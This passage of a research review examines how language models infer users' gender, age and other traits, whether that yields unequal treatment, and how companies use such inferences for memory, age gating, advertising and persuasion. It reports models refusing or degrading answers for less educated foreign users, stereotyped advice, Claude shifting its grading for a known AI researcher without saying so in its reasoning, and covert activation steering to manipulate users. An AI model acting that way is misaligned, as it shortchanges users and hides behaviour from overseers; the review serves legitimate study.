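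The decoder's output matched users' true gender 61% of the time and the revealed belief 73% of the time. When asked directly, Llama gave the true gender 56% of the time. A linear probe trained on true gender predicted the revealed belief less accurately than the decoder did, as the programming example would suggest.

That difference between 61% and 73% is good evidence that the model's beliefs about users differ from the truth in real conversations, but its size is hard to interpret. The researchers had trained the decoder to predict revealed beliefs and dropped the conversations in which the model's belief was unstable. The probe also had less information, because it read only the last five tokens. For the larger Llama 3.1 70B, the decoder matched true gender only 47% of the time, while direct questions matched it 26% or 6% of the time, depending on their form. Choi and colleagues suspect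 that asking a model directly becomes less reliable as models grow more capable.

A language-model decoder could also recover the conversation from the activations and make its own guess. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested this on general facts, such as a country's currency. A Llama decoder of the *LatentQA* type averaged 64%, the same as the model scored when it read the original text. In another test, a separate model reconstructed the text from the activations, and answers based on the reconstruction were about as good as the decoder's on most tasks. So when a decoder outputs "male" after a PRISM conversation, the answer may reflect the first model's belief, or the decoder may have applied the same stereotype to the same words.

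Choi and colleagues have some evidence against the second explanation. They found neurons in Llama that contributed to an inference about the user's country and increased their activation without changing the message. As they turned up 14 neurons linked to France, Llama became more likely to write "France" in the information box, and the decoder's answer changed accordingly. A decoder that only recovered the original words should have kept its old answer, unless activating those neurons also made the recovered text look more French.

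The researchers also tried adjusting the activations until the decoder gave a chosen answer. When the decoder read only one middle layer, its answer soon changed, but Llama's behaviour changed much less. Adjustments made using a decoder that read every layer were better at changing both. A decoder can therefore read a belief accurately from a part of the activations that has little influence on the reply.

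### Updating and reporting a user's age

If a model has a belief about its user, that belief should change when someone else starts typing. In an informal experiment with Llama-3.2-3B, a researcher trained age probes on 600 of the Harvard group's scripted conversations. The researcher then had another model write conversations in which the first two messages came from one age group and the next three from another. In some, a child announced that his mother was taking over. In others, the messages switched without warning from talk of teddy bears to a memo about project deadlines.

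The probe switched to the new age group almost immediately after an announcement, and took an average of zero to two turns without one. The abrupt versions don't show whether the probe responded to a changed belief or a changed topic, since a probe that linked memos with adults would switch just as fast. The researcher also stopped counting at the first correct reading, so the result doesn't show whether the new reading lasted.

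Llama did much worse when the researcher asked it for the user's age group. It answered "child" for most users in every age group. Asking it to answer with a code word for the age group didn't help much, though a model this small may struggle with the code itself. Steering its activations towards the correct group improved both kinds of answer.

If the probe was right, Llama had information about the user's age that it couldn't report. But the probe was trained on chats that ended with a sentence the Harvard group had added about the user, and that sentence may itself have prompted the estimate. Either way, the probe and the direct question gave different answers about the same user, and there is no obvious reason to call one answer, rather than the other, the model's belief.

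### Asking may create the belief

The same doubt applies to belief self-distillation. While a model explains how to bleed a radiator, it may have no estimate of the user's income. When asked whether the income is low, middle or high, it has to pick one, because Holmov and colleagues offer no "don't know" option. If it had no estimate before the question, it can infer one from the conversation in order to answer. Holmov and colleagues acknowledge that beliefs may depend on how one asks for them. Depending on the model, 22% to 28% of the versions of a question produced an answer other than the model's most common one.

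Holmov and colleagues can reply that they compute **v** from the conversation alone, before anyone asks about the user, so its 128 numbers must already contain whatever is needed to predict the answer. But that could be information from which a belief can be formed, rather than the belief itself. Suppose a user asks about carburettors, and **v** contains only the information that the conversation was about carburettors. When asked the user's gender, the second copy answers "male" because it has the same stereotypes as the first. The loss is low and a probe on **v** can predict the answer, even though neither copy had assigned the user a gender before the question. **v** has ample room for such information, because 31 of its 128 numbers would be enough to describe the 13 belief distributions, which have 44 possible answers between them.

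Models can readily make up a user's demographics. *DAIQ* gave 18 models 212 neutral questions, such as what to know before going on a cruise, and asked about the person who wrote each one. GPT-4.1 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok-4 assigned attributes nearly every time, while GPT-5 almost always declined. When the models did answer, they mostly chose male, white, urban, well-off and well-educated. Instructing them to abstain removed most of the answers about gender and race. The reported belief therefore depends heavily on the request, though a model that doesn't report an estimate may still have one.

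Testing for revealed beliefs avoids asking the model directly about the user, but the request may itself force a choice, as when an obituary needs a pronoun. When Choi and colleagues asked Llama for a story about the user, the main character was nearly always female, whatever the conversation had been about. They found only two requests that worked well for gender on the 8B model, and none free of heavy bias for the 70B model or for other attributes.

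### Evidence from unprompted behaviour

A convincing test would compare the model's answers to an ordinary question, such as one about salary, without asking it to describe the user. Researchers could choose conversations in which women had discussed the same subjects, and use the model's activations to identify which gender it had inferred for each woman. If the women it took for men got different advice from the others, neither their true gender nor the topic could explain the difference. Researchers could then change the activations to indicate the other gender, keeping the change within the range found in real conversations. If the advice changed too, that would show that the model's belief had an effect.

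Such a test would not require the model to hold the belief before the salary question. A model might form the belief only when it needed it for the reply, and the user would still be affected. The test should establish whether ordinary requests are enough to make the model form the belief.

*DAIQ* took a small step in this direction by comparing three models' ordinary answers to each question with answers written for a man and for a woman. The ordinary answers were slightly closer to the version for the gender the model had guessed separately. When GPT-4.1 Mini guessed "male", its ordinary answers were an average distance of 0.93 from the man's version and 0.96 from the woman's. The difference was close to zero when Gemini 2.5 Pro guessed "male". The question's topic could also produce this pattern, since a question about caregiving may lead a model both to guess "female" and to give an answer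 that resembles one written for a woman.

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic, sometimes replied in Russian, Arabic or another language to messages written entirely in English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, using two language models. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, so the researchers don't have to ask about the user or choose a list of attributes to look for.

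In the Russian case, the descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker well before it wrote any Russian. The user's message mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". They then found faulty training examples that paired prompts translated into English with replies left in the original language.

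Here the model's mistaken belief about a person seems to have shaped a reply that nobody had prompted for. But this is only one kind of error in an unfinished model, and the faulty examples may have taught the model to spot translated prompts and switch language without forming any belief about the user. The written descriptions also sometimes contain false details, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues look for recurring themes and check them by other methods.

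In *user awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues told Claude models who the user was, through an email address and a short note, then set tasks unrelated to the user. When the user was a well-known AI researcher rather than an ordinary user, Claude's marks for another answer were on average 0.11 points out of 10 lower, and it was 1.5 percentage points less confident of solving hard problems. Its visible reasoning mentioned the user's identity in only 0.84% of about 14,000 trials, so reading the reasoning would rarely have revealed the effect. But the researchers supplied the identities, and being a well-known AI researcher isn't a demographic attribute. The same design could test age or class if the model had to infer them from earlier conversation.

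## Unequal treatment based on inferred traits

A model that acts on a belief about its user doesn't necessarily treat that user unfairly. Suppose a man asks for a plan to start running, and the model infers that he is about 70. A gentler first month, which would be right for many people of that age, *suits the user*. Recommending bowls is *stereotyped*, because he asked about running. An answer is *worse* if it is inaccurate or contains less of what he asked for, as when the model leaves out the interval training it explains to younger users, or refuses and sends him to a doctor.

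To test for unequal treatment, researchers start by sending a model the same request with two different cues about the user and comparing the replies. Worse answers are the easiest kind to identify, if the right answer doesn't depend on who is asking. In that case, researchers can grade both replies and count refusals.

It is harder to tell a suitable answer from a stereotyped one, because both fit the user's group. One test is to give the model the fact it was using the trait to guess. If the man adds that he already runs 10 km three times a week, a model that used his age only to estimate his fitness should drop the gentle plan. If it still recommends bowls, it is relying on a stereotype of old people. Another test is to show users both replies, unlabelled, and ask which is more helpful. An answer can also be both stereotyped and wrong, as when the Harvard researchers made LLaMA2-Chat treat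 a user as poor and it claimed there were no direct flights to Hawaii.

### Career advice after a mention of sport

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti looked for stereotyping in career advice. They took 200 pairs of jobs from an existing bias test, each with one stereotypically male and one stereotypically female job. A system prompt imitated a chatbot's memory of past chats and mentioned a sport the user did, which the researchers had chosen with their gender probes. The user then asked which of the two jobs would be best and told the model to reply with only that job. The researchers ran each pair five times.

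GPT-5 recommended the male-stereotyped job in 82.7% of cases when the conversation mentioned a male-associated sport, and in 62.5% when it mentioned a female-associated one. But when users asked for advice "as a man" or "as a woman", it refused over 98% of the time and asked for more context. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti conclude that GPT-5 acts on a gender it has inferred but declines to reason from one the user states. Some of the difference may come from the wording, because their example of the explicit question doesn't tell the model to reply with only a job.

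The size of the effect is also unclear. In the paper's text, both percentages are shares of male-stereotyped jobs, which makes the gap 20 points. But the chart's caption refers to "stereotypical" recommendations, so 62.5% could instead be the share of female-stereotyped jobs after female-associated sports. The gap would then be 45 points. The experiment had no condition without a sport, so it can't show which sports moved the advice away from GPT-5's default.

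Both gaps are large, but GPT-5 could have produced either one without inferring a gender. Suppose the memory mentions boxing and GPT-5 must choose between security guard and librarian. If texts about boxers mention security guards more often than librarians, a model that had learned only this association would choose security guard.

The two explanations make different predictions. If the memory described the user as a woman who boxes, a model relying on gender should move towards "librarian", while a model relying on the direct association should hardly move. If the memory was about the user's brother boxing, only the direct association should still push the model towards "guard". Another test would be to edit the gender direction and leave the sport unchanged. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti could have tried this on GPT-OSS, an open model that they also tested on career advice. They found that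 steering along the gender direction changed models' guesses about whether a user was named Luna or Max, but they don't report the same edit for career advice. Outside researchers can't make it on GPT-5 because its activations aren't public. The career experiment is therefore good evidence that mentioning a hobby can change advice, but weak evidence that an inferred gender causes the change.

The results of a smaller test, which used first names, are harder to explain without gender, because a first name reveals little else about a person except age and background. GPT-OSS received a first name as the memory and suggested sports the user could do. It suggested dance, hip-hop and zumba twice as often for female-sounding names, and jiu-jitsu, taekwondo and powerlifting over twice as often for male-sounding ones. But the test used only ten names, and the users never said what they enjoyed, so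 it doesn't show whether a stated preference would have overridden the stereotypes.

### Guesses from neutral questions

GPT-5 was also among the most cautious models in *DAIQ*, where it almost always declined to guess who had written a neutral question. The career results suggest that such caution doesn't stop cues from affecting a model's advice.

The high rates of guessing in other models are partly due to the instructions. The prompt told each model to choose the best option for every trait and gave only two options, such as "Male" and "Female", without an "Unknown". A revised prompt nearly eliminated guesses about gender and race, but it both added "Unknown" and forbade assumptions based on stereotypes, so it isn't clear which change mattered more. Claude Haiku 4.5 abstained far more than the older Claude 3.5 Haiku. Some models that abstained on gender and race still guessed other traits.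 Qwen2.5-72B, for example, assigned an education level to over 95% of the questions.

The models' explanations contain familiar stereotypes. In the example about preparing for a cruise, the model chose "female" because it associated planning ahead with women, and "high income" because cruises cost money. The models tended to infer "female" from questions about care or travel planning and "male" from technical vocabulary. They often gave little or no reason for choosing "male", as if it were the default.

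*DAIQ* also gives an example of answers that are stereotyped but not plainly worse. GPT-4.1 Mini explained the benefits of mutual funds differently for a man and a woman. In the researchers' summaries, the man's version emphasised professional management and minimal administrative effort, while the woman's emphasised small investments and planning for major financial goals. Both are reasonable introductions, but a woman who wanted to know who would manage her money might have had to ask a follow-up question.

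### Questions that should have the same answer for everyone

Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, tested models on questions whose answers shouldn't depend on the user's identity. They placed each PRISM conversation before each of 534 questions about health, law, benefits, politics and salaries. A doctor confirmed that a patient's demographics shouldn't change the advice for any of the symptoms in the health questions. For yes-or-no questions, the researchers measured the probability that Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B assigned to each answer.

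The researchers called a question "sensitive" to an identity if the answers for that group differed significantly from those for a reference group, such as white users or men. Chance alone would make about 5% of questions sensitive. In some areas, more than half were sensitive for Black users compared with white users, or for women compared with men.

With thousands of conversations, however, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant. Suppose the probability of "yes" typically varies by 10 percentage points between conversations, and there are 3,000 independent conversations from men and 3,000 from women. A gap of only half a point, such as 62% versus 62.5%, would be significant, but most users would still get the same answer. For the medical and legal questions, the researchers also chose the versions on which each model was most uncertain, so questions on which the models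 were more certain would probably show fewer differences.

The average differences were small. The largest salary gap was just over $400. In the other areas, the charts for gender and ethnicity extend to about 0.1 on the logit scale, which would raise a probability of 50% to 52.5%. Some patterns are still worrying. The models were less likely to tell older users to see a doctor about the same symptoms, and less likely to tell women and non-binary users that they were eligible for benefits.

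Kearney and colleagues measured whether the answers were consistent, not whether they were correct. The user was eligible in half of the benefits questions and ineligible in the other half. If a model answers "not eligible" slightly more often for women, it will make more mistakes about eligible women and fewer about ineligible women, so its overall accuracy for women might not fall. But a woman who wrongly believes she is ineligible may never apply, while an ineligible man who applies will find out from the rejection.

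The study can't show that inferred traits caused these differences. The researchers controlled for whether a conversation was open-ended, controversial or about the user's values, but not for its topic, which predicted advice better than demographics did in the later work on PRISM. Some users may also have stated their identity, so the model didn't have to infer it. The two models' biases tended to go in the same direction on medical (correlation 0.68) and political questions (0.81), but in opposite directions on legal questions (−0.52). The legal differences therefore look more like quirks of each model than a bias both learned from similar training text.

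### Less educated and non-native users in 2024

There is clearer evidence that older models gave some users worse answers. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B on 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. They put a short biography of the user before each question. One invented user, Alexei, wrote in broken English about fishing and fixing cars in his Russian village.

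Claude refused 10.9% of questions when a biography described the user as foreign and less educated, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. It refused 3.0% for less educated Americans and 3.8% for highly educated foreigners, so the rate rose much only when the two traits were combined. Claude correctly answered a question about nuclear bombs when it came without a biography, but when the biography described a less educated Russian user, it refused and offered to talk about fishing or folk music instead.

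The researchers also wrote biographies that differed in education but had the same hobbies and very similar language. The table gives the percentage of science questions each model answered correctly.

| Model | No biography | American, more educated | American, less educated | Iranian, more educated | Iranian, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
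| Claude 3 Opus | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |

Claude scored 25 points lower for the less educated Iranian users than for the more educated ones, while GPT-4's score barely changed. Refusals counted as incorrect, so Claude may have been able to answer many of the questions it refused. Llama did worse with each of the four biographies than with none, even when the biography described a highly educated American, so adding any biography may have interfered with its answers.

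Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that their biographies were caricatures, which may have exaggerated the results. Some of Claude's replies also adopted the user's voice. When asked about investing, it answered in broken English and described life in "my village". Claude seems to have been playing the character in such cases, which is a different failure from deciding that a user wouldn't understand the answer, though both leave the user with a poor answer.

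### Dialect and stated race

Another 2024 study, by Hofmann and colleagues in *Nature*, found that dialect could trigger prejudice that a stated race did not. As Haq and Saldías summarize it in *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), the models described African Americans fairly positively when the text named their race, but judged them negatively when only dialect implied it. The gap was especially large for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Kearney and colleagues note that the models also gave defendants harsher sentences when their tweets were in African American English. In that test, the models were judging the author of a text, not helping a user.

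Haq and Saldías tested how two newer models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B, treat users. The models had to complete 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia. In three versions of the prompt, the user said he was a sales executive and a Black, white or Singaporean man. In the other three, the user stated no identity and gave the instruction in standard English, African American English or Singlish, a Singaporean variety of English.

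Qwen never refused. The table shows how often Gemma gave a *soft refusal*, meaning it didn't complete the sentence but cited no policy against doing so. A typical soft refusal was a request for the full prompt. The percentages are based on about 2,200 replies to each version.

| User's prompt | Soft refusals | Share of replies |
|---|---|---|
| States that he is Black | 630 | 29% |
| States that he is white or Singaporean (two versions combined) | 848 | 19% |
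| African American English | 116 | 5% |
| Standard English, no stated identity | 95 | 4% |
| Singlish | 16 | Under 1% |

Changing "White" to "Black" in the stated identity raised Gemma's probability of refusal by 7.5 percentage points in the researchers' statistical model. Only that word differed, so this is good evidence that Gemma responded to the stated race.

Haq and Saldías also argue that dialect acts as a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safety training, but their counts support this less well. African American English produced slightly more refusals than standard English without a stated identity, and only Singlish produced fewer. Most of the gap between dialect and stated identity appeared for white and Singaporean users too. The prompts that stated an identity also included an occupation and the words "I need help with this", so Gemma may have responded as if a longer request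 would follow.

About 98% of Gemma's refusals were soft. Asking a user to complete an unfinished sentence is hardly censorship, but it does mean the user has to send another message. When Gemma answered, the differences were slight. On a measure of similarity to the Wikipedia text, which normally runs from 0 to 1, answers for the user identified as Black scored 0.008 lower than those for the white user. Individual answers could differ more. For one former congressman, replies to the users identified as Black and Singaporean referred vaguely to "legal trouble", while replies to the dialect prompts mentioned his corruption conviction and time in prison.

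These results don't show whether newer models have lost the prejudice that Hofmann and colleagues found, because completing sentences for a user is a different task from judging a defendant. The test also used a single invented sentence to represent the dialect. In the earlier comparison of four kinds of cue, African American English did change OLMo 2's advice.

### ChatGPT and users' names

OpenAI's own research found much less stereotyping in ChatGPT. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) used 1.1 million English messages from ChatGPT users. They had six OpenAI models answer the same opening messages for users with different first names. Because each message stayed the same across names, its topic can't explain a consistent difference between the answers, as it might in the PRISM studies.

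Another language model compared pairs of answers without knowing which name each was for. It decided whether giving one answer to a woman and the other to a man would be a harmful stereotype, and if so, which way round. The score for a message was

net rate = share of pairs that fit the stereotype − share that reverse it

The subtraction is needed because the same model can answer the same message differently each time. One user asked for projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. If men and women each get education projects half the time, 25% of pairs will have education for the woman and engineering for the man, and 25% will have the reverse, so the net rate is zero. If women get education projects 60% of the time and men 40%, the shares are 36% and 16%, and the net rate is 20%.

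For gender, the net rate across a random sample of messages was below 0.1%, but it was higher for open-ended tasks. When users asked for a story, it exceeded 2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model. Every other model stayed below 1% on all tasks. Rates for race were generally lower, though human raters agreed less with the language model's judgements about race than with those about gender. The researchers found no significant differences in accuracy, clarity or other measures of quality by gender or race. Stereotyping was 3 to 12 times as strong before the final stage of training, in which developers reward preferred answers.

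The low rates don't necessarily conflict with the career experiment. Many ordinary messages, such as a request to divide 44 by 4, give the model no opportunity to apply a stereotype, while Bouchaud and Ramaciotti made the model choose between two stereotyped jobs. A name may also be a weak cue, as it was for race in the four-cue comparison.

Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that testing names misses differences in what people write about and how they write. At the time, ChatGPT had access to the user's name in only about 15% of chats. The study also covers only the first message, so it can't detect a bias that develops over a long conversation. OpenAI was assessing its own products with private data, so outside researchers can repeat the method but not check the figures.

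### Small averages and badly served users

A net rate of 0.1% could mean that every message has a tiny chance of getting a stereotyped answer, or that one message in a thousand always gets one. In the second case, anyone who sends that message is affected.

The same is true of salaries. If a fixed share of a group is affected, and each affected person loses the same amount, then

average gap = share of users affected × loss for each

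If a model gives 2% of women a salary figure that is $15,000 too low and treats the rest the same as men, the average gap is $300. That is close to the gaps found on PRISM. But a $300 gap could also mean that every woman gets a figure $300 too low, which would hardly matter in a salary negotiation.

Differences can also cancel out in an average. Suppose a model is 10 percentage points more likely to send women than men to a doctor for headaches, but 10 points less likely to send them for chest pain. The average difference over equal numbers of both questions is zero, even though a woman with chest pain is at greater risk. This is one reason Kearney and colleagues report the share of sensitive questions as well as the average bias.

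Unequal treatment of a small group may have little effect on the overall refusal rate. If 1% of Claude 3 Opus's users had resembled the less educated foreign users in the 2024 test, their extra refusals would have raised the overall rate by only about 0.07 percentage points, even though Claude refused them three times as often.

Mistaken inferences about users, as in the earlier programming example, also shrink the average gap. Suppose a model recommends $2,000 less to anyone it infers is a woman, and it infers this about 55% of women and 45% of men. The average gap between actual women and men is then 10% of $2,000, or $200, but more than half of the women and nearly half of the men get the full $2,000 reduction.

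These examples show that a small average difference doesn't rule out serious harm to some users, but they aren't evidence of such harm. To look for it, researchers could take a user's conversation, change only the cue, and ask the question enough times with each version to separate a real difference from random variation. They could then report how many users' answers changed substantially. The PRISM studies can't do this because their conversations have no matching versions with a different cue. OpenAI's method creates matching versions, so researchers could use it to identify the individual messages for which a user's name makes the most difference.

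## Using inferred traits to influence or restrict people

The models in those tests treated groups differently without anyone planning it. A company could also deliberately use an estimate of a person's traits to choose which advertisement she sees, which subjects a chatbot will discuss with her, or which argument it tries first. What the company can do depends on which parts of the system it controls. The third row of this table covers *open-weight* models such as Llama, whose internal numbers anyone can download.

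| Who | Read or edit activations | Retrain the model | Write prompts and stored memories | Choose among draft replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Operator using a provider's model | Usually not | Only if the provider offers it | Yes | Yes |
| Anyone running an open-weight model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Access to a model's output alone can sometimes give more influence than the ability to retrain it. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested ways to make models better at changing political opinions, which participants rated from 0 to 100. Retraining open models on 9,000 persuasive conversations added a statistically insignificant 0.3 points. A second method, which needed only the models' output, generated at least 12 draft replies at each turn and sent the one that a separate model predicted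 would be most persuasive. This added 2.3 points on open models and about 0.6 on closed ones. It enabled the small Llama 3.1 8B to shift opinions by about 9 points instead of 6, which matched or beat the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

The table also doesn't show how many people each party can reach. Someone running Llama on a home computer can edit its activations freely but has to find people to talk to it. The provider of a popular chatbot can edit its model's activations and already has many users.

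### Editing activations or writing a profile

Suppose a company that sells investments wants its chatbot to treat a customer as old and wealthy. The model's provider could steer its activations along the directions for age and wealth. The provider or an operator could instead write in the system prompt: "The customer is about 70 and has large savings. Talk about security before returns."

A written instruction takes much less work than an edit to the model's estimate of the user. It requires no labelled conversations, probes or tuning of the edit's strength. It also specifies how the model should use the information, whereas an edit changes only the estimate, and the company can't be sure the model will respond as intended. Edits can also change the model's estimates of other attributes, as Holmov and colleagues found.

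Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, did not need access to GPT-4's internals to tailor messages to individuals. They built a web application that inserted each participant's demographics and politics into a GPT-4 prompt and produced thousands of individually tailored messages while people waited.

A manipulator could hide an edit more easily than a written profile. An employee, an auditor or a court can read a written profile, and a persistent user may get the chatbot to repeat it. An edit adds nothing to the conversation, so someone with only the transcript could not find it. The provider would still have the code and the stored direction, which an investigator inside the company could find. An edit might also get around a model's caution about stated traits. GPT-5 refused to give career advice "as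 a woman", but its advice changed with the user's sport.

### The notes ChatGPT keeps

Written profiles are already in everyday use. ChatGPT has a memory feature that saves short notes about a user and draws on them in later chats. Because the model writes these notes as text, nobody has to read or edit its activations to use them.

In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, an ACM Web Conference paper, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied the notes of real users. They recruited 80 regular ChatGPT users, mostly from Europe and the United States, who requested their data under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and donated it. Of these users, 65 had notes in their histories, 2,050 in total.

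Only 84 of the notes, or 4%, followed a message in which the researchers detected a request to remember or forget something. ChatGPT created the other 96% automatically. The researchers searched for terms such as "remember", "save" and "note that". The terms they list are all English, but 48 of the 80 participants lived in Germany, Italy, France or Spain, so the search may have missed some requests. A second study, *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), found that 95.4% of 7,051 memory updates happened automatically, with no significant differences between demographic groups.

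OpenAI says ChatGPT may save useful details without being asked, but should not save sensitive ones, such as race, religion or health, unless the user requests it. Dash and colleagues had GPT-4o label the notes using the GDPR's definitions. It labeled 28% of them as containing personal data and 7% as containing "special category" data, which includes health, religion and ethnicity. About 35% of participants had a note about their health. These percentages are approximate, because GPT-4o's labels matched the researchers' for only 74% of a sample of 100 notes.

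Most of the notes record what users said, not what ChatGPT guessed. GPT-4o rated 77% as stated or paraphrased from the user's history, 14% as logical inferences, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. One user asked for "bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT noted that the user likes Nirvana. The abstract's higher figure of 84% "directly grounded" in what users wrote is based on how many of a note's words also appear in the user's history, including earlier notes. Common words such as "user" and "is" raise that figure, so the 77% is more informative.

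The memory feature is therefore weak evidence that ChatGPT infers demographics, but better evidence that a chatbot can collect information more useful to a manipulator than demographics. GPT-4o found descriptions of the user's mental state in 52% of the notes, usually a wish or a goal. One note recorded a fear of failure over career decisions. Another recorded that a user relied heavily on ChatGPT's advice because they had little money and limited access to doctors. That note would be more useful to someone selling a dubious remedy than the user's age and gender.

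### Age prediction in ChatGPT

OpenAI openly infers one demographic attribute, age, and restricts people based on the result. According to its help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, a system estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18. It may use signals such as the general topics a person discusses, the times of day they use ChatGPT, how they use the account, and how long the account has existed. OpenAI's January 2026 announcement, *Our approach to age prediction*, described behavioural and account signals and the user's stated age, but its examples didn't include topics.

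If ChatGPT predicts that a user may be under 18, it moves the account to a version for teenagers, even if the user gave an adult's date of birth. That version may reduce graphic violence, content that promotes extreme dieting, and sexual, romantic or violent roleplay. It also shows no advertisements. The prediction can change, so an adult may lose access to something she used before.

An adult can reverse the decision by sending a live selfie or a government ID to Persona, an outside company. Persona deletes the image within seven days and passes on a date of birth or an age estimate. OpenAI notes that verification isn't available for every account. Where it is, a misclassified adult has to give up some privacy to get ordinary service back.

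The help page gives no error rates, so the number of adults affected is unknown. Even an accurate system can wrongly restrict many adults if most users are adults. Suppose 100 of 1,000 users are under 18, and the system flags 90 of them along with 5% of the adults. Then 45 of the 135 people it restricts, or a third, are adults. Lowering the threshold to catch more teenagers would also flag more adults.

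The page also omits how much each signal counts and which topics suggest youth. A teacher who plans lessons with ChatGPT might discuss the same subjects as her pupils, so she could be mistaken for someone their age. The times at which she uses it might correct that mistake, or reinforce it if she works school hours.

This system is meant to protect teenagers, and without guessing ages, OpenAI would have to rely on the birth dates they enter or ask everyone for identification. But the example shows that inferring traits is no longer just a research finding, because a product already applies rules based on it. It also shows that a company can restrict users without using the chat model's internal representation of them. The signals OpenAI names are properties of the account and its conversations, and OpenAI doesn't say on the page whether the system reads the chat model's activations.

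### Advertising based on conversations

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026, for users of its Free and Go plans. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, the advertisements are labelled and appear below a reply. The system chooses them using the current conversation and the user's general location and language. If she has turned on personalisation, it can also use her past chats, her reactions to earlier advertisements, and ChatGPT's memories, including notes about her wishes and plans.

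OpenAI also says that it doesn't place advertisements near conversations about health or politics, and that advertisers never see chats or memories. Users can turn personalisation off and view the topics used to select advertisements for them. Personalised advertisements were not initially available in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

Two phrases on the page are vague. "Select signals from your broader ChatGPT experience" could include an inferred gender or income, or could mean only topics. Advertisers can also make "targeting selections", which the page doesn't explain. OpenAI's companion page for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*, describes "context hints", which are relevant topics or keywords listed by the advertiser, and doesn't mention demographic targeting. But advertisers may not need demographic targeting, because a hint such as "bridesmaid dresses" will reach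 mostly women without anyone inferring a user's gender.

In *Improving Your Recommendations on Our Apps With AI at Meta*, Meta (2025) announced that from 16 December 2025, in most regions, it would use people's text and voice conversations with its AI to help choose the posts and advertisements they see on its platforms. In Meta's example, a user who chats about hiking might see hiking groups and advertisements for boots. Meta said that more than a billion people used Meta AI each month.

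In the announcement, Meta lists topics it won't use for advertising: religion, sexual orientation, politics, health, racial or ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs and trade union membership. It doesn't list age, gender or income, or say whether it infers them from chats. It also doesn't explain what happens when a permitted topic suggests an excluded trait, such as when a user who never mentions diabetes asks for a week of low-sugar dinners. EPIC, a US privacy organisation, objected that chats are much more sensitive than ordinary behavioural data because they may reveal relationships, mental health concerns and political views.

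| Use | Information the company names | What it leaves unstated |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT age prediction | Topics, times and patterns of use, age of the account, stated age | Error rates, the weight of each signal |
| ChatGPT advertising | Current chat, location, language; optionally past chats, memories and ad history | Which "select signals" and "targeting selections" it allows |
| Meta advertising | Text and voice exchanges with Meta AI | Whether it infers age, gender or income from them |

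Other companies have connected chatbots to advertising systems they already had. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) reports that Google and Microsoft fill the ad space in AI Overviews and Copilot with ads from existing campaigns. Google's existing ranking systems and signals apply there too, so anything advertisers could already target may still affect which ads a user sees.

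In all of these cases, the companies describe choosing which advertisements or posts a person sees. None of their pages describes steering a chat model along a demographic direction, and OpenAI states that its advertising runs on separate systems and doesn't influence what ChatGPT writes. This is limited reassurance, because a company that steered its model against its users would have little reason to say so on a help page, and the users couldn't detect the steering from their transcripts.

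### Whether knowing someone's traits makes persuasion work better

Much of the worry about user models assumes that a chatbot that knows who you are can persuade you more easily. This holds only if different people respond best to different messages:

gain from targeting = average effect when each group gets its best message − average effect of the best single message

Suppose a campaign has two messages and measures how many points each one moves people's opinions.

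| Message | Effect on men | Effect on women | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| B | 6 | 7 | 6.5 |

Sending A to everyone gives an average of 7. Sending A to men and B to women gives 7.5, so knowing everyone's gender raises the average by half a point. If A were better for both groups, knowing gender would not raise the average at all.

The best-known evidence for a large gain comes from Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues' *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025). They had 900 people debate a question, such as whether students should wear school uniforms, against GPT-4 or another participant. In half the conditions, they gave the opponent the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation, and they prompted GPT-4 to use this information "astutely". Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before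 and after a debate of about ten minutes.

The table gives the change in the odds that participants ended up agreeing more with their opponent, compared with debates against a human who had no such information.

| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| Human with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

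Only the top row differs significantly from the human baseline, but testing whether the personal data made the difference requires comparing the two GPT-4 rows with each other. The ratio of their odds is 1.812 / 1.219 = 1.487, a gain of 48.7%. The original article reported this gain as significant, with a P value of 0.04. In September 2026, the researchers corrected a calculation error (*Author Correction*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026). The correct P value is 0.07, and the interval runs from −2.9% to +127.6%, so the data are consistent with a large benefit or none. Salvi and colleagues now write that they can't conclusively establish an advantage for personalisation from this comparison. Each condition had only 150 debates, so the experiment could miss even a sizeable effect.

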